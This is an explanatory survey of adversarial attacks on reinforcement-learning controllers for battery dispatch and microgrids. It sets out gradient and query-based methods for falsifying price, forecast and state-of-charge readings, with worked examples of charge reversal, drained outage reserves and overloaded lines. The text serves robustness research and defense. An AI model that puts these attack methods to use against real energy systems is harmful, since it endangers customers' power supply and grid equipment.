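# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning for economic dispatch and microgrid energy management

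## How a learned dispatch agent works and which of its inputs can be falsified

Economic dispatch is the task of choosing how much power each generator and storage unit should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost within the power system's physical limits. Microgrid energy management is the same task for a microgrid, a local network of loads, generators and storage that can run connected to the main grid or on its own (islanded). Operators have usually used fixed rules or optimisation software for this task. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more. The trained network is called an agent, and its rule for turning measurements into decisions is its policy. The adversarial attacks discussed here alter the measurements the network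 reads, without changing the network itself.

### One house with a battery

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an Italian household with 3 kW of solar panels, a 21 kWh battery and a grid connection. Once an hour, the agent chooses how much of the difference between solar output and household demand the battery should handle. If the panels produce more than the house uses, that share of the surplus charges the battery and the house sells the rest. If they produce less, the battery supplies that share of the shortfall and the house buys the rest. Faster controllers, usually classical automation, hold voltage and frequency steady, so the agent deals only with money and stored energy.

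Over a test year, the agent cut total costs, including battery wear, by only 6.7% compared with leaving the battery idle, the best of the fixed rules. An attack that raised the agent's costs by a little over 7% would therefore cancel the entire saving.

### The task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. At each step t, the agent reads the state, chooses an action and receives a reward r(t). Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(t).

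In the Italian household the state is ten numbers. They are the battery's state of charge (its stored energy as a share of capacity), its temperature, estimates of demand and of solar output, the buying and selling prices, and four numbers that encode the time of day and of year. The two estimates are simply the previous hour's values. The action is a number *a* between 0 and 1:

battery power = *a* × (solar output − demand)

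grid power = (1 − *a*) × (solar output − demand)

The reward adds up trading income or expense, battery wear priced as a fraction of a €3,000 replacement, and a penalty for any command the battery could not carry out. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of test problems for reinforcement learning, uses almost the same formulation.

*Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) models a larger site of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, with solar and wind power, a 5,300 kWh battery, hydrogen storage and a 180 kW diesel generator for grid outages. The agent sets battery and generator power directly. Its battery command ranges from −1 (charge at 530 kW) to +1 (discharge at 530 kW). The reward subtracts operating cost and a penalty of 5 Australian dollars (AUD) per kilowatt-hour of unmet demand, about sixteen times the average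 purchase price.

An attacker's influence is limited by how designers define the agent's actions. In the Italian household, the real surplus or shortfall determines whether the battery charges or discharges, so a false reading can change how much power it takes in or supplies but not the direction. Rockhampton's signed command lacks this safeguard, as does the five-step menu, from full discharge to full charge, in *A New Error Temporal Difference Algorithm for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In both, a false reading can cause charge reversal, meaning that the battery charges when the unattacked agent would have discharged it, or discharges when that agent would have charged it.

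### Why a penalty is not a limit

An optimiser treats a line rating or a voltage band as a condition that every solution must meet. A learned agent is instead penalised for violations, and it learns to avoid the penalty on average over the situations that came up in training. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) explains why designers accept this weaker form of constraint. A hard limit shows only whether it has been violated, while a smooth penalty also gives the learning algorithm a direction in which to improve. Designers must then choose the penalty's weight. According to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), too small a weight leaves voltage violations in place and too large a one makes the agent overcautious.

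After training, the agent is a fixed function from readings to commands. It no longer receives penalties for violations, and nothing in it computes a reward or checks a limit. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that operators cannot prove that such an agent will avoid violations in service. False readings increase this risk because they can give the agent combinations of inputs that training never covered.

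Protection has to come from other layers between the command and the equipment. The nearest one is clipping, which cuts a command back to what the equipment can accept. Atef and colleagues do this for the Rockhampton battery with a cap on discharge over each interval Δt:

maximum discharge = the smaller of rated power and (state of charge − minimum) × capacity × efficiency / Δt

This cap depends on the charge reading, so a false reading can make it unsafe. Suppose the minimum charge is 20%, the true charge is 22%, and the discharge efficiency is 0.95. The correct cap for the next hour is about 101 kW. If the reading is 27%, the formula allows 352 kW, and an hour at that power takes the battery down to 15%. This cannot happen in the simulation, where the clipping uses the true charge. Clipping to network limits can also fail. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026),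 a review of building controllers, cites a correction layer that still left voltage violations of up to about 1% of nominal voltage, and it concludes that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

Some designs also check commands by simulation. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) computes the grid's state one step ahead from its measured state and rejects any command that would load a line beyond its rating.

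The last two layers do not depend on the agent's data. A battery management system, the battery's own protective electronics, stops charging or discharging at set limits regardless of the agent's commands, though its sensors and estimates can also be wrong. Network protection consists of the relays, breakers and fuses that disconnect a line or site when current or voltage goes out of range. These devices act on local measurements, so false data sent to the agent does not affect them. But they protect equipment by switching it off, which can leave customers without power. All of this assumes that nobody has wired the agent to bypass the safeguards. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the cybersecurity agencies CISA (US) and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of putting AI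 into industrial control.

### What a falsified observation changes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count five places where an attacker can strike a learned agent: its environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. Most research on dispatch concerns observations. (Poisoning, which corrupts the data an agent learns from, is a separate problem.)

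*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of an attack on an agent's observations. An adversary replaces the true state *s* with a false one, ν(*s*). The agent chooses its action from ν(*s*), but the environment moves to its next state from *s*. If a false reading shows a half-empty battery as full, the next hour still starts with the battery half empty. If a household's agent reads a false low price at seven in the evening, the household still pays the real price for what it buys.

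Without some restriction on ν the problem is trivial, so Zhang and colleagues confine the false state to a permitted set around the true one. That set is usually a box, meaning that no input may move by more than ε, the perturbation budget, on a scale where each input runs roughly from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues use ε = 0.05. Solar output at Rockhampton ranges from 0 to 7,973 kW, so an attacker with this budget can shift the solar reading by about 400 kW, close to the community's average load of 469 kW. The attacker can also misstate the energy stored in the battery by up to 265 kWh.

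A small perturbation budget is only a proxy for being hard to detect. Grid operators check whether their measurements agree with one another under a model of the network. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) describes two kinds of false data. One changes a fraction of the readings in proportion to their size. The other changes the readings together so that they still fit the linear model used in the check, which therefore cannot detect the change, however large it is.

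### The gradient attack

Most of the experiments use one family of methods, which began with image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method. Let *J* measure how far the network's output has moved from what it should be, and let ∇*J* be the list of slopes of *J* with respect to each input. The false input is

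x′ = x + ε · sign(∇*J*)

The attack moves each input by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. This does the most damage for small changes because *J* is then nearly linear, so each input contributes separately. The total damage is about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so it tends to grow with the number of inputs.

In a hypothetical example, an agent is discharging a battery. Raising a reading from the bottom of its scale to the top would increase the discharge command by 300 kW for price, 200 kW for load and 150 kW for state of charge, and reduce it by 250 kW for solar output. An attacker who can shift each reading by 5% of its scale (ε = 0.05) lowers the first three and raises the fourth, which reduces the command by 0.05 × (300 + 200 + 150 + 250) = 45 kW. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel.

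Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, first applied the method to reinforcement-learning agents, which were playing Atari games. A policy has no correct label, as a photograph does, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and pushed the output away from it. In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. That figure does not carry over to dispatch, because a dispatch agent reads perhaps ten to thirty numbers, while the Atari agents read thousands of pixels.

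One large step is crude where the network bends. The stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small ones:

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign(∇*J* at x(k)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π projects any input beyond the budget back to the nearest edge of the permitted box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this method the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from many random starting points and found that it consistently caused similar amounts of damage, so they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from image classifiers.

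Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, apply the repeated form of the attack to a network that forecasts electricity prices. They take ten steps of 4ε/30 each, which together come to a third more than the budget ε. They then remove changes that would reveal the attack, such as solar generation at night. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which push the output away from its normal value, from targeted ones, which pull it towards a value the attacker chooses. This distinction matters in dispatch because a slightly wrong battery command costs almost nothing. The basic attack has another weakness in dispatch, which is that it maximises the error in the present command, while the most expensive error may be one that leaves the battery unable to do what is needed six hours later.

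### With and without the network's weights

Computing ∇*J* exactly requires the agent's weights. An attack that uses them is called white-box, and one that doesn't is called black-box. The American standards institute NIST (2025) also defines gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's layout but not its weights. White-box results are best read as an upper bound on the risk, and Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) present theirs this way in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

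An attacker without the weights can estimate the slopes by querying the agent. For each input, Chen and colleagues compute the attacker's objective with the input raised by a small amount *h* and again with it lowered by *h* from its original value, then divide the difference by 2*h*. Only the sign of the estimate has to be right. With 31 inputs, each gradient step takes 62 queries. In their tests the whole attack took under half a second on average per decision, so computing time is no obstacle when the agent acts once an hour.

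Gaining access to the agent is the harder part of an attack. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use, but this reasoning applies better to a public cloud service than to a controller in a battery cabinet. Records of past readings and commands may be easier to obtain. Broda-Milian and colleagues train a substitute network on such records, compute the attack on the substitute and feed the result to the real agent. This works but requires larger distortions. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that attacks on game-playing agents weakened when the attacker knew less about the target.

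### Where each input comes from

| Input | Usual source | Who could plausibly alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Data feed from a market operator or retailer | An intruder at the data provider or on the site's link to it |
| Weather, solar and load forecasts | Outside service, or a model at the site that uses outside data | An intruder or insider at the service; anyone able to change the data behind the forecast |
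| Present load | Electricity meter | The customer; an intruder on the local network; a person with physical access |
| Present solar output | Inverter or a separate meter | An intruder who reaches the device or its remote service; a dishonest supplier |
| State of charge | Estimator that works from battery voltage and current | Someone with access to the battery's sensors, software or communications |

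Broda-Milian and colleagues attack an agent that runs a battery in a residential building. The agent reads all of these, and many of its 31 inputs are predictions 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The researchers assume that the attacker can rewrite any of the 31, which is generous to the attacker because the inputs would reach a real site by several routes. They defend the assumption by noting that some common industrial protocols let a person already on the local network change messages in transit, and that criminals have hijacked consumer energy devices before.

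The inputs differ in how much access an attacker needs to falsify them. Prices and forecasts come from outside the site, so an attacker can corrupt them without going near it, as Kortmann and Cramer observe of factories that schedule production by price. Prices are also easier for the defender to check, because markets commonly settle them a day ahead and the site can compare a published price with a second source. Nobody outside the site can confirm the battery's state of charge, which has to be estimated because it can't be measured directly. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024) show in *Invisible Manipulation* that an attacker can steer this estimate by falsifying voltage and current measurements. If the estimator simply adds up current over time, a small, steady error will also accumulate from hour to hour.

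### How researchers measure the damage

Adversarial regret is how much an attack worsens a performance measure compared with the same agent unattacked, so its meaning depends on the measure. Studies of buildings mostly report operating cost, energy drawn from the grid, peak demand, and ramping, which is how sharply demand changes from one hour to the next. Studies of networks count constraint violations. For example, *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* records the fraction of connection points with voltage out of range and the fraction of lines above their thermal rating. Other measures include unserved load, which is the demand that the site fails to meet, and battery throughput, which is the total energy that passes in and out of the battery and a rough guide to wear.

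Cost figures can hide unmet demand and battery use. Atef and colleagues report a yearly operating surplus of AUD 195,691 at Rockhampton, with 99.77% of demand met. The unmet 0.23% is about 9,400 kWh, or about AUD 47,000 at the penalty rate used in training, but the surplus does not include that penalty. Battery use is charged at one Australian cent per kilowatt-hour, which comes to AUD 398 for the year. An attack could therefore double the battery's throughput, and the added charge would reduce the surplus by only 0.2%.

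## What false prices, forecasts and charge readings can do in principle

The harm an attacker can do depends on which input they falsify, as a hypothetical battery illustrates. The battery charges or discharges at up to 1 MW, holds 2 MWh, loses no energy, and must be half full at the start and end of a four-hour period. The electricity price is €40 per MWh for the first two hours and €120 for the last two. The best schedule buys 1 MWh in the cheap hours, which fills the battery, and sells it in the expensive hours, for a profit of €80.

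Suppose an agent chooses the best schedule for whatever four prices it reads, while the site buys and sells at the real prices.

| Prices the agent reads (€/MWh, first two hours / last two) | What the battery does | Real profit | Stored energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 120 (true) | Buys 1 MWh, then sells it | €80 | 1 → 2 → 1 |
| 90 / 170 (all raised by 50) | The same | €80 | 1 → 2 → 1 |
| 60 / 100 (difference halved) | The same | €80 | 1 → 2 → 1 |
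| 81 / 79 (order just reversed) | Sells 1 MWh, then buys it back | −€80 | 1 → 0 → 1 |
| 120 / 40 (fully reversed) | Sells 1 MWh, then buys it back | −€80 | 1 → 0 → 1 |

### Which price errors cost money

Reversing the prices completely reverses when the battery charges and discharges, causing an adversarial regret of €160. The battery stays within its charge range throughout, so the attack does not trigger its management system to intervene.

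Raising every price by €50 changes nothing. The battery ends with the energy it started with, so it sells exactly as much as it buys, and the €50 added to each purchase comes back with each sale. If q(t) is the energy sold in hour t (negative for a purchase) and k is the false rise, then

Σ (p(t) + k) · q(t) = Σ p(t) · q(t), because Σ q(t) = 0

*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) extends this result to batteries that lose energy. If a battery returns a fraction η of the energy it takes in, adding k to every price has the same effect as raising the cost of buying by k(1 − η). With η = 0.85, buying a megawatt-hour at €40 and selling the energy returned at €120 per MWh earns 0.85 × 120 − 40 = €62. A false rise in every price would have to exceed about €413 per MWh before the trade looked unprofitable.

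The size of a price error is therefore a poor guide to its cost. Halving the difference between the cheap and expensive hours does no harm, while moving each price by €41 does as much harm as moving it by €80. Kortmann and Cramer explain such jumps for factories that schedule production by price. The factories' scheduling problem is a linear program, so the possible schedules form a solid with flat faces, and the cheapest schedule lies at a corner. The prices set the direction in which the optimiser searches. A small turn in that direction leads to the same corner, but a larger one leads to a different corner. Mirroring the prices around their average turns the direction much more than shifting them all up or down does, so mirrored forecasts cost the factories more despite their smaller numerical error. Even without an attacker, the most accurate price forecast does not always earn a battery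 the most money, as *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) shows.

A limit on the price error also limits the loss, provided that the schedule really is the best one for the false prices. Suppose the attacker can move each price by at most €10. The order of the two price levels can then be reversed only if they really differ by less than €20, and a reversal costs twice the difference, so the attacker gains less than €40. Mukherjee and Panda prove a general version. For a lossless battery,

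lost profit ≤ Σ |e(t)| · |q\*(t) − q̂(t)|

where e(t) is the price error in hour t after subtracting the average error, q\*(t) is the energy sold under the best schedule, and q̂(t) is the energy sold under the schedule chosen from the false prices.

A uniform price shift can still harm a neural network's decisions, because nothing in the network enforces the energy balance that makes such a shift harmless. Consider an agent that reads only the present price and has learned to buy below €80 and sell above it. If every price it reads is €50 too high, it sees €90 in the first hour and sells its 1 MWh for the real price of €40. It then has nothing to sell when the price reaches €120. If it later replaced the energy at €40, it would make no profit.

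A uniform rise in prices can also harm an exact optimiser if the software caps prices at a legal maximum before using them. India's main electricity exchange has such a ceiling, and Mukherjee and Panda show that capping forecasts at it can remove the price differences that make trading worthwhile. Suppose the battery's market has a ceiling of €150, and a false feed adds €110 to true prices of €40 and €120. The false prices are €150 and €230, but the software caps both at €150. If trading has any cost, the best response is then not to trade, and the site loses its €80 gain.

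### A false state of charge

The next case begins at the start of the two expensive hours, with true prices and no requirement to end half full. The battery is at 50% charge, or 1.0 MWh, but the agent reads 60%, or 1.2 MWh. It therefore sells 1.2 MWh, to be delivered at a steady 0.6 MW, and the battery runs out after an hour and forty minutes.

If the site is connected to the main grid, other generators supply the missing 0.2 MWh and the site pays for it at the imbalance price, the charge for energy sold but not delivered. At €200 per MWh, it pays €40. The buyer has already paid the site €24 for that energy, so the site loses only €16 compared with selling just the 1.0 MWh it had.

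If the microgrid is islanded, 0.6 MW of demand has no supply for the last twenty minutes unless a backup generator has that much capacity to spare and can start in time. Without one, the unserved load is 0.2 MWh, which would count as AUD 1,000 at the penalty Atef and colleagues used to train their Rockhampton agent, AUD 5 per kilowatt-hour. This figure could be too low, because in some islanded microgrids the battery's inverter sets the voltage and frequency for everything else. An empty battery could then black out the whole site, not just the part of the load it was serving.

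A charge reading that is too low does less harm. If the agent reads 40%, it sells only 0.8 MWh and forgoes €24, but the unsold 0.2 MWh stays in the battery for another day.

### A false load forecast

Load forecasts matter most when equipment has to be started in advance. Suppose an islanded site forecasts a load of 2.0 MW for one evening hour, and its battery can supply 1.0 MW for that hour. The site keeps a reserve of 10% of the forecast in case demand is higher or a generator fails, so it needs 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 MW of generators running.

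If the attacker lowers the forecast to 1.7 MW, the site schedules only 0.87 MW of generators under the same rule. It can supply at most 1.87 MW, so when demand turns out to be 2.0 MW, it is 130 kW short and has no reserve. The load meter shows the true demand by then, but it is too late to bring a slow-starting generator online. A grid-connected site would import the missing 130 kWh and pay about €26 at the same imbalance price.

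A smaller falsification may go unnoticed. With a false forecast of 1.85 MW, the site can supply 2.035 MW, so every customer has power. But the real reserve is 35 kW instead of 200 kW, so the failure of even a small generator would cut customers off. Overstating the forecast mainly wastes money. With a forecast of 2.3 MW, the site runs 330 kW of generators it doesn't need.

Research on larger systems has linked false load data to both financial and physical harm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response*, describe attacks in which false load data lead to financial losses and damaged equipment. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies in which false load forecasts led to losses, disruptions and blackouts. The effect of an attack also depends on the hour. Using Texas data, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy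 Storage Facility* (2022) found that the hours most vulnerable to cost increases fell between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand and prices are high. In some other hours, the attack lowered costs.

### Wrong preferences and wrong limits

These cases differ because prices and physical readings enter the dispatch problem in different places. An optimiser solves

minimise cost(x, prices) over all schedules x in F(state of charge, load)

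where F is the feasible region, the set of schedules that the equipment can carry out. Kortmann and Cramer point out that a false price changes only the cost being minimised and leaves the feasible region as it was. The optimiser ranks the possible schedules wrongly, but the one it picks is still possible. A false charge reading or load forecast changes F itself. The optimiser may then pick a schedule that is the best of those it considers and that the real equipment cannot carry out.

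A learned agent processes prices and charge readings in the same network, so an unusual price can produce a command that breaks an operating limit. If a later step clips the command using the true state of charge, false prices can still raise the battery's operating costs but can't push it past its charge limits.

Even with an exact optimiser, a false price can have physical consequences if the model leaves out a relevant limit. Suppose the line to the site is rated at 2.5 MW and the evening load is 2.0 MW. A battery discharging at 1 MW reduces the flow on the line to 1.0 MW. If reversed prices make it charge at 1 MW instead, the flow is 3.0 MW, a fifth above the line's rating, although the battery is within its own limits. This is plausible where one company owns the battery and another runs the line.

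A false price feed can also reach many batteries at once. If 500 such batteries charge at full power when they should be discharging at full power, the grid has 1,000 MW less power than expected, which is comparable to losing a large power station. The €160 estimate would then no longer hold, because it assumes, as Mukherjee and Panda do, that the battery is too small to affect the market price, and 500 batteries buying at the evening peak would drive the price up.

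False prices can also cause physical harm by changing when the battery charges. The reversed prices in the first example leave the battery empty instead of full when the expensive hours begin. If the main grid fails then, the site has 2 MWh less backup energy, even though the attacker falsified only prices and no limit was broken before the failure.

A grid connection can have the opposite effect, so that a false reading of a physical quantity leads to a higher electricity bill instead of a shortage. The kind of input shows where the error enters the decision, but the consequence also depends on what else can supply the missing power.

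### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues built their definition of an observation attack into a general theory, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process only the permitted set B(s), from which the attacker's rule ν picks the false state. With transition probabilities P, rewards R and discount factor γ, the value of state s under attack, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there, satisfies

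V_ν(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_ν(s′)]

Here π(a | ν(s)) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it reads the false state, and s′ is the next state. The false state appears only in π, so P and R use the true state. In the charge example, ν(s) is 1.2 MWh, so the agent sells 1.2 MWh. The battery held only 1.0 MWh, so it is empty in the next state, and R includes the imbalance bill.

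The worst attacker, ν\*, makes V_ν(s) as low as possible. Unlike the basic gradient attack, ν\* takes later hours into account. For example, it could make the agent sell stored energy at a low price at noon, leaving less in the battery for the evening, when it will be needed.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this attacker can take away. If V(s) is the value without an attack, then

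maxₛ [V(s) − V_ν\*(s)] ≤ α · maxₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where ŝ is any permitted false state and D is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for the true state and for the false one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 if the false reading makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of likely actions do not overlap. The constant is

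α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · max |R|

where max |R| is the largest reward or loss possible in one step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original proof had dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The corrected constant is

α = 2 · max |R| / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 the correction raises the multiplier of max |R| from 19,802 to 20,000, so it makes little practical difference.

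The bound is useful mainly for training. If an agent's actions barely change under any permitted false reading, the agent cannot lose much, so designers can train it to keep those changes small. Li and colleagues use this approach to train a scheduler for electricity, heat and gas.

### Why the bound is loose for a battery

As an estimate of loss the bound is far too high for the example battery. The most that 1 MW can earn or lose in an hour at €120 per MWh is €120. Suppose that γ is 0.99 per hour and that the agent always picks one command from a fixed menu. D is then 1 whenever the false reading changes the command, and the bound is

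2 × 120 / 0.01² = €2,400,000

If the four-hour price pattern occurs once a day and the battery is idle the rest of the time, the real limit is €160 a day. The total over all future days, discounted at the same rate, is less than €750, so the bound is more than 3,000 times too high.

Most of the excess comes from the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), which allows for one wrong action putting the agent in a bad position from which it never recovers, as can happen when a robot falls over. But the battery returns to half full every day, and its power and capacity limit how much can be bought or sold. The distance D adds to the excess because it gives selling 0.51 MWh instead of 0.50 MWh the same weight as a complete reversal.

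The bound also assumes that the agent is always in the most sensitive state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that the best action is usually the same for the true and false observations, so most false readings should not matter to an agent that acts optimally. Andam and colleagues replace the maximum over states with an average over the states the agent visits. If the attack changes the battery's command only in the four trading hours at the start of each day, this average lowers the bound to about €440,000, which is still hundreds of times too high.

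For a battery, it is simpler and more informative to calculate the difference in income between the best and worst schedules it could physically follow. This gives the €160 directly and requires no knowledge of the network. However, it covers only trading income, not imbalance charges, battery wear or customers without power.

### Attacks that increase income

A single reward total can hide a broken limit if the attack also raises income. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses two totals, one for reward and one for constraint violations, and the second must stay below a threshold. A policy is called tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the threshold. Such a policy must break the constraint, since otherwise it would itself be the best permitted policy, so an attack that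 raises the agent's reward above that permitted best makes the agent unsafe.

A false charge reading could raise income while draining the energy a battery must keep for outages. Suppose a battery holds 1.0 MWh and must keep 0.4 MWh in reserve. With a correct reading and a price of €120 per MWh, the agent sells 0.6 MWh and earns €72. If an attacker raises the reading to 1.2 MWh, the agent sells 0.8 MWh and earns €96. That is €24 more, but it leaves only 0.2 MWh, half the required reserve. An operator who watched only revenue would not notice the shortage until an outage.

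Liu and colleagues also prove that, where tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy uses up its whole allowance for violations on average. Dispatch has the same tendency, because spare capacity on a line or unused energy in a battery earns nothing. Their limit on the extra violation cost from falsifying one observation is

2Lε · [p · C + γC / (1 − γ)]

where ε is the perturbation budget, L measures how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its readings, C is the largest violation cost in one step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of reaching an unsafe state in the next step. A smaller p means more distance from the limits. From exactly half full, no command lasting one hour can take the example battery outside its range. With 0.3 MWh left, an hour of discharging at full power would.

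Designers can create this distance by keeping the battery away from its limits. A margin of 0.2 MWh at each end of the range would keep the battery within those limits even if the charge reading were wrong by up to ten percentage points. In the original four-hour example, the battery would then trade 0.8 MWh instead of 1.0 MWh, lowering its profit from €80 to €64.

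## Simulated attacks on building batteries, measured by energy use and cost

The worked examples above assume an agent that picks the best schedule for the data it receives. A trained network is less predictable, so researchers attack one in a simulator and measure the extra energy use or cost. In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) described what they believed was the first attack on a learned agent for demand response, which means shifting electricity use to suit prices or the needs of the grid. They searched for the false data with a particle swarm, which is a set of candidate attacks. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the best position found by any candidate. The search needs no gradients, and it also identified the data points most vulnerable to attack.

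In a 2022 paper in *Applied Energy*, Zeng, Qiu and Sun extended the problem to several buildings. They trained an adversary to falsify the readings that the buildings' agents received, then alternated between training the agents and the adversary so that the agents learned to cope with the false readings.

Broda-Milian and colleagues describe a single battery in much more detail. Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), adds results from the same experiments.

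### One battery in CityLearn

CityLearn is a simulator for testing controllers on groups of buildings. It uses simplified models of buildings with heat pumps, electric heaters and optional batteries or heat stores (*Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking*, 2024). Broda-Milian and colleagues simulated one house with solar panels and a battery, hour by hour, using a year of data recorded in California. Of the agent's 31 inputs, six encode the time, four are the electricity price and its three forecasts, and four are the load, solar output, state of charge and net consumption. Nearly all the rest are weather readings and forecasts.

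The main measure is the energy that the house draws from the grid, divided by what it would draw without a battery:

consumption score = Σ max(0, g(h)) with the battery / Σ max(0, g(h)) without it

Here g(h) is the net energy drawn in hour h, which is negative when the house exports. A score of 1.0 means the battery and its agent bring no improvement, and lower is better. The same scoring applies to the average daily peak and the ramping.

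Of the two main agents trained, the discrete agent picks one of 20 commands, from full discharge to full charge, and the continuous agent can choose any value in between. Without an attack, the discrete agent scored 0.88 for consumption and 0.89 for daily peaks, so it cut each by more than a tenth. Its ramping score was 1.09, slightly worse than having no battery. The continuous agent performed about as well.

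### Why changing nearly every command did little

The first attacks were untargeted, so they succeeded whenever they changed the agent's command. Two refined gradient methods changed about 99% of the discrete agent's commands over the year. The consumption score rose only to 0.91 and 0.93 under these methods, so the attacked battery still saved 7% to 9% of the energy.

Broda-Milian found that the false commands were on average only two or three places from the true ones on the menu of 20, and that charge reversal occurred in only 6.4% of hours under one method and 7.5% under the other. The errors also tended to fall on either side of the usual command, so they partly cancelled. Suppose the agent would normally add 25% of the battery's capacity in each of four sunny hours. If an attack makes it add 35%, 15%, 35% and 15% instead, the battery is just as full at the end.

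Broda-Milian also tried attacking only the half of the hours in which the agent expected the most future reward, but this did no more harm than attacking a random half. Researchers first used this kind of timing against agents playing the video game Pong, where one wrong move at a critical moment loses the point. CityLearn has no comparable moment, because its grid can supply unlimited power at any hour.

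### How much harm was possible

To find the worst case, the researchers trained a second agent with the reward reversed, so it learned to make the house draw as much energy as possible. Each hour, they searched for false readings that would make the first agent issue the second agent's command. This targeted attack raised the consumption score to 3.27, the daily peak score to 2.93 and the ramping score to 17.46.

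The scoring formula exaggerates the loss because it doesn't subtract energy returned to the grid. If a battery takes 5 kWh from the grid at two in the morning and returns it at three, the formula counts 5 kWh of consumption. The second agent had learned to alternate between heavy charging and heavy discharging, and the household's own demand was the same in every run, so most of the extra energy probably went into the battery and back to the grid. CityLearn's cost score, which also gives no credit for exports, roughly tripled too. A household paid a fair price for its exports would lose much less money, though the constant cycling would wear out its battery.

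The attack was also easy to see. In a typical hour, the most distorted input was wrong by 29% of its range, and in the worst hour by 80%. Temperature readings were off by several degrees throughout. Agents with less training were easier to steer, but an agent with a tenth of the training still required distortions two-thirds as large.

### Reversing the battery with small errors

The researchers then designed an attack that needs much smaller distortions because it does not insist on one particular command. A discrete agent gives every command a rating z and issues the one with the highest rating. If y is the usual command, an untargeted attack tries to make this margin negative:

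z(y) − max z(i), over every other command i

The grouped loss takes the maximum over a smaller set G, which contains only commands in the opposite direction:

z(y) − max z(i), over the commands i in G

In a hypothetical case, the agent rates "charge by 50%" at 4.0, "charge by 40%" at 3.9, the best discharge command at 2.5 and full discharge at −3.0. An untargeted attack has to overcome a margin of only 0.1, but it slows charging only slightly. Forcing full discharge means overcoming a margin of 7.0. The grouped attack succeeds with any discharge command, so it can switch the battery from charging to discharging by overcoming a margin of 1.5.

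To apply this, the attacker adds a layer to a copy of the network that outputs only the highest charging rating and the highest discharging rating, so existing attack software can treat the agent as a two-class classifier. A continuous agent has a single output y, positive for charging and negative for discharging, so its extra layer outputs y and −y. The attack then always pushes the command towards the opposite sign. A direct attack on the same agent is designed only to move the command as far as possible, so moving it from moderate to full charging counts as success.

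Broda-Milian and colleagues compared the two losses using projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a budget of ε = 0.05.

| Measure | Continuous agent, direct attack | Continuous agent, grouped loss | Discrete agent, direct attack | Discrete agent, grouped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption score | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Daily peak score | 1.11 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| Ramping score | 1.12 | 2.06 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
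| Hours with charge reversal | 27% | 95.7% | 4.2% | 26.1% |

Under the attack with the grouped loss, the house with the continuous agent drew 24% more energy than it would have without a battery, and about 40% more than when the agent was not attacked. Its average daily peak was nearly double the peak without a battery.

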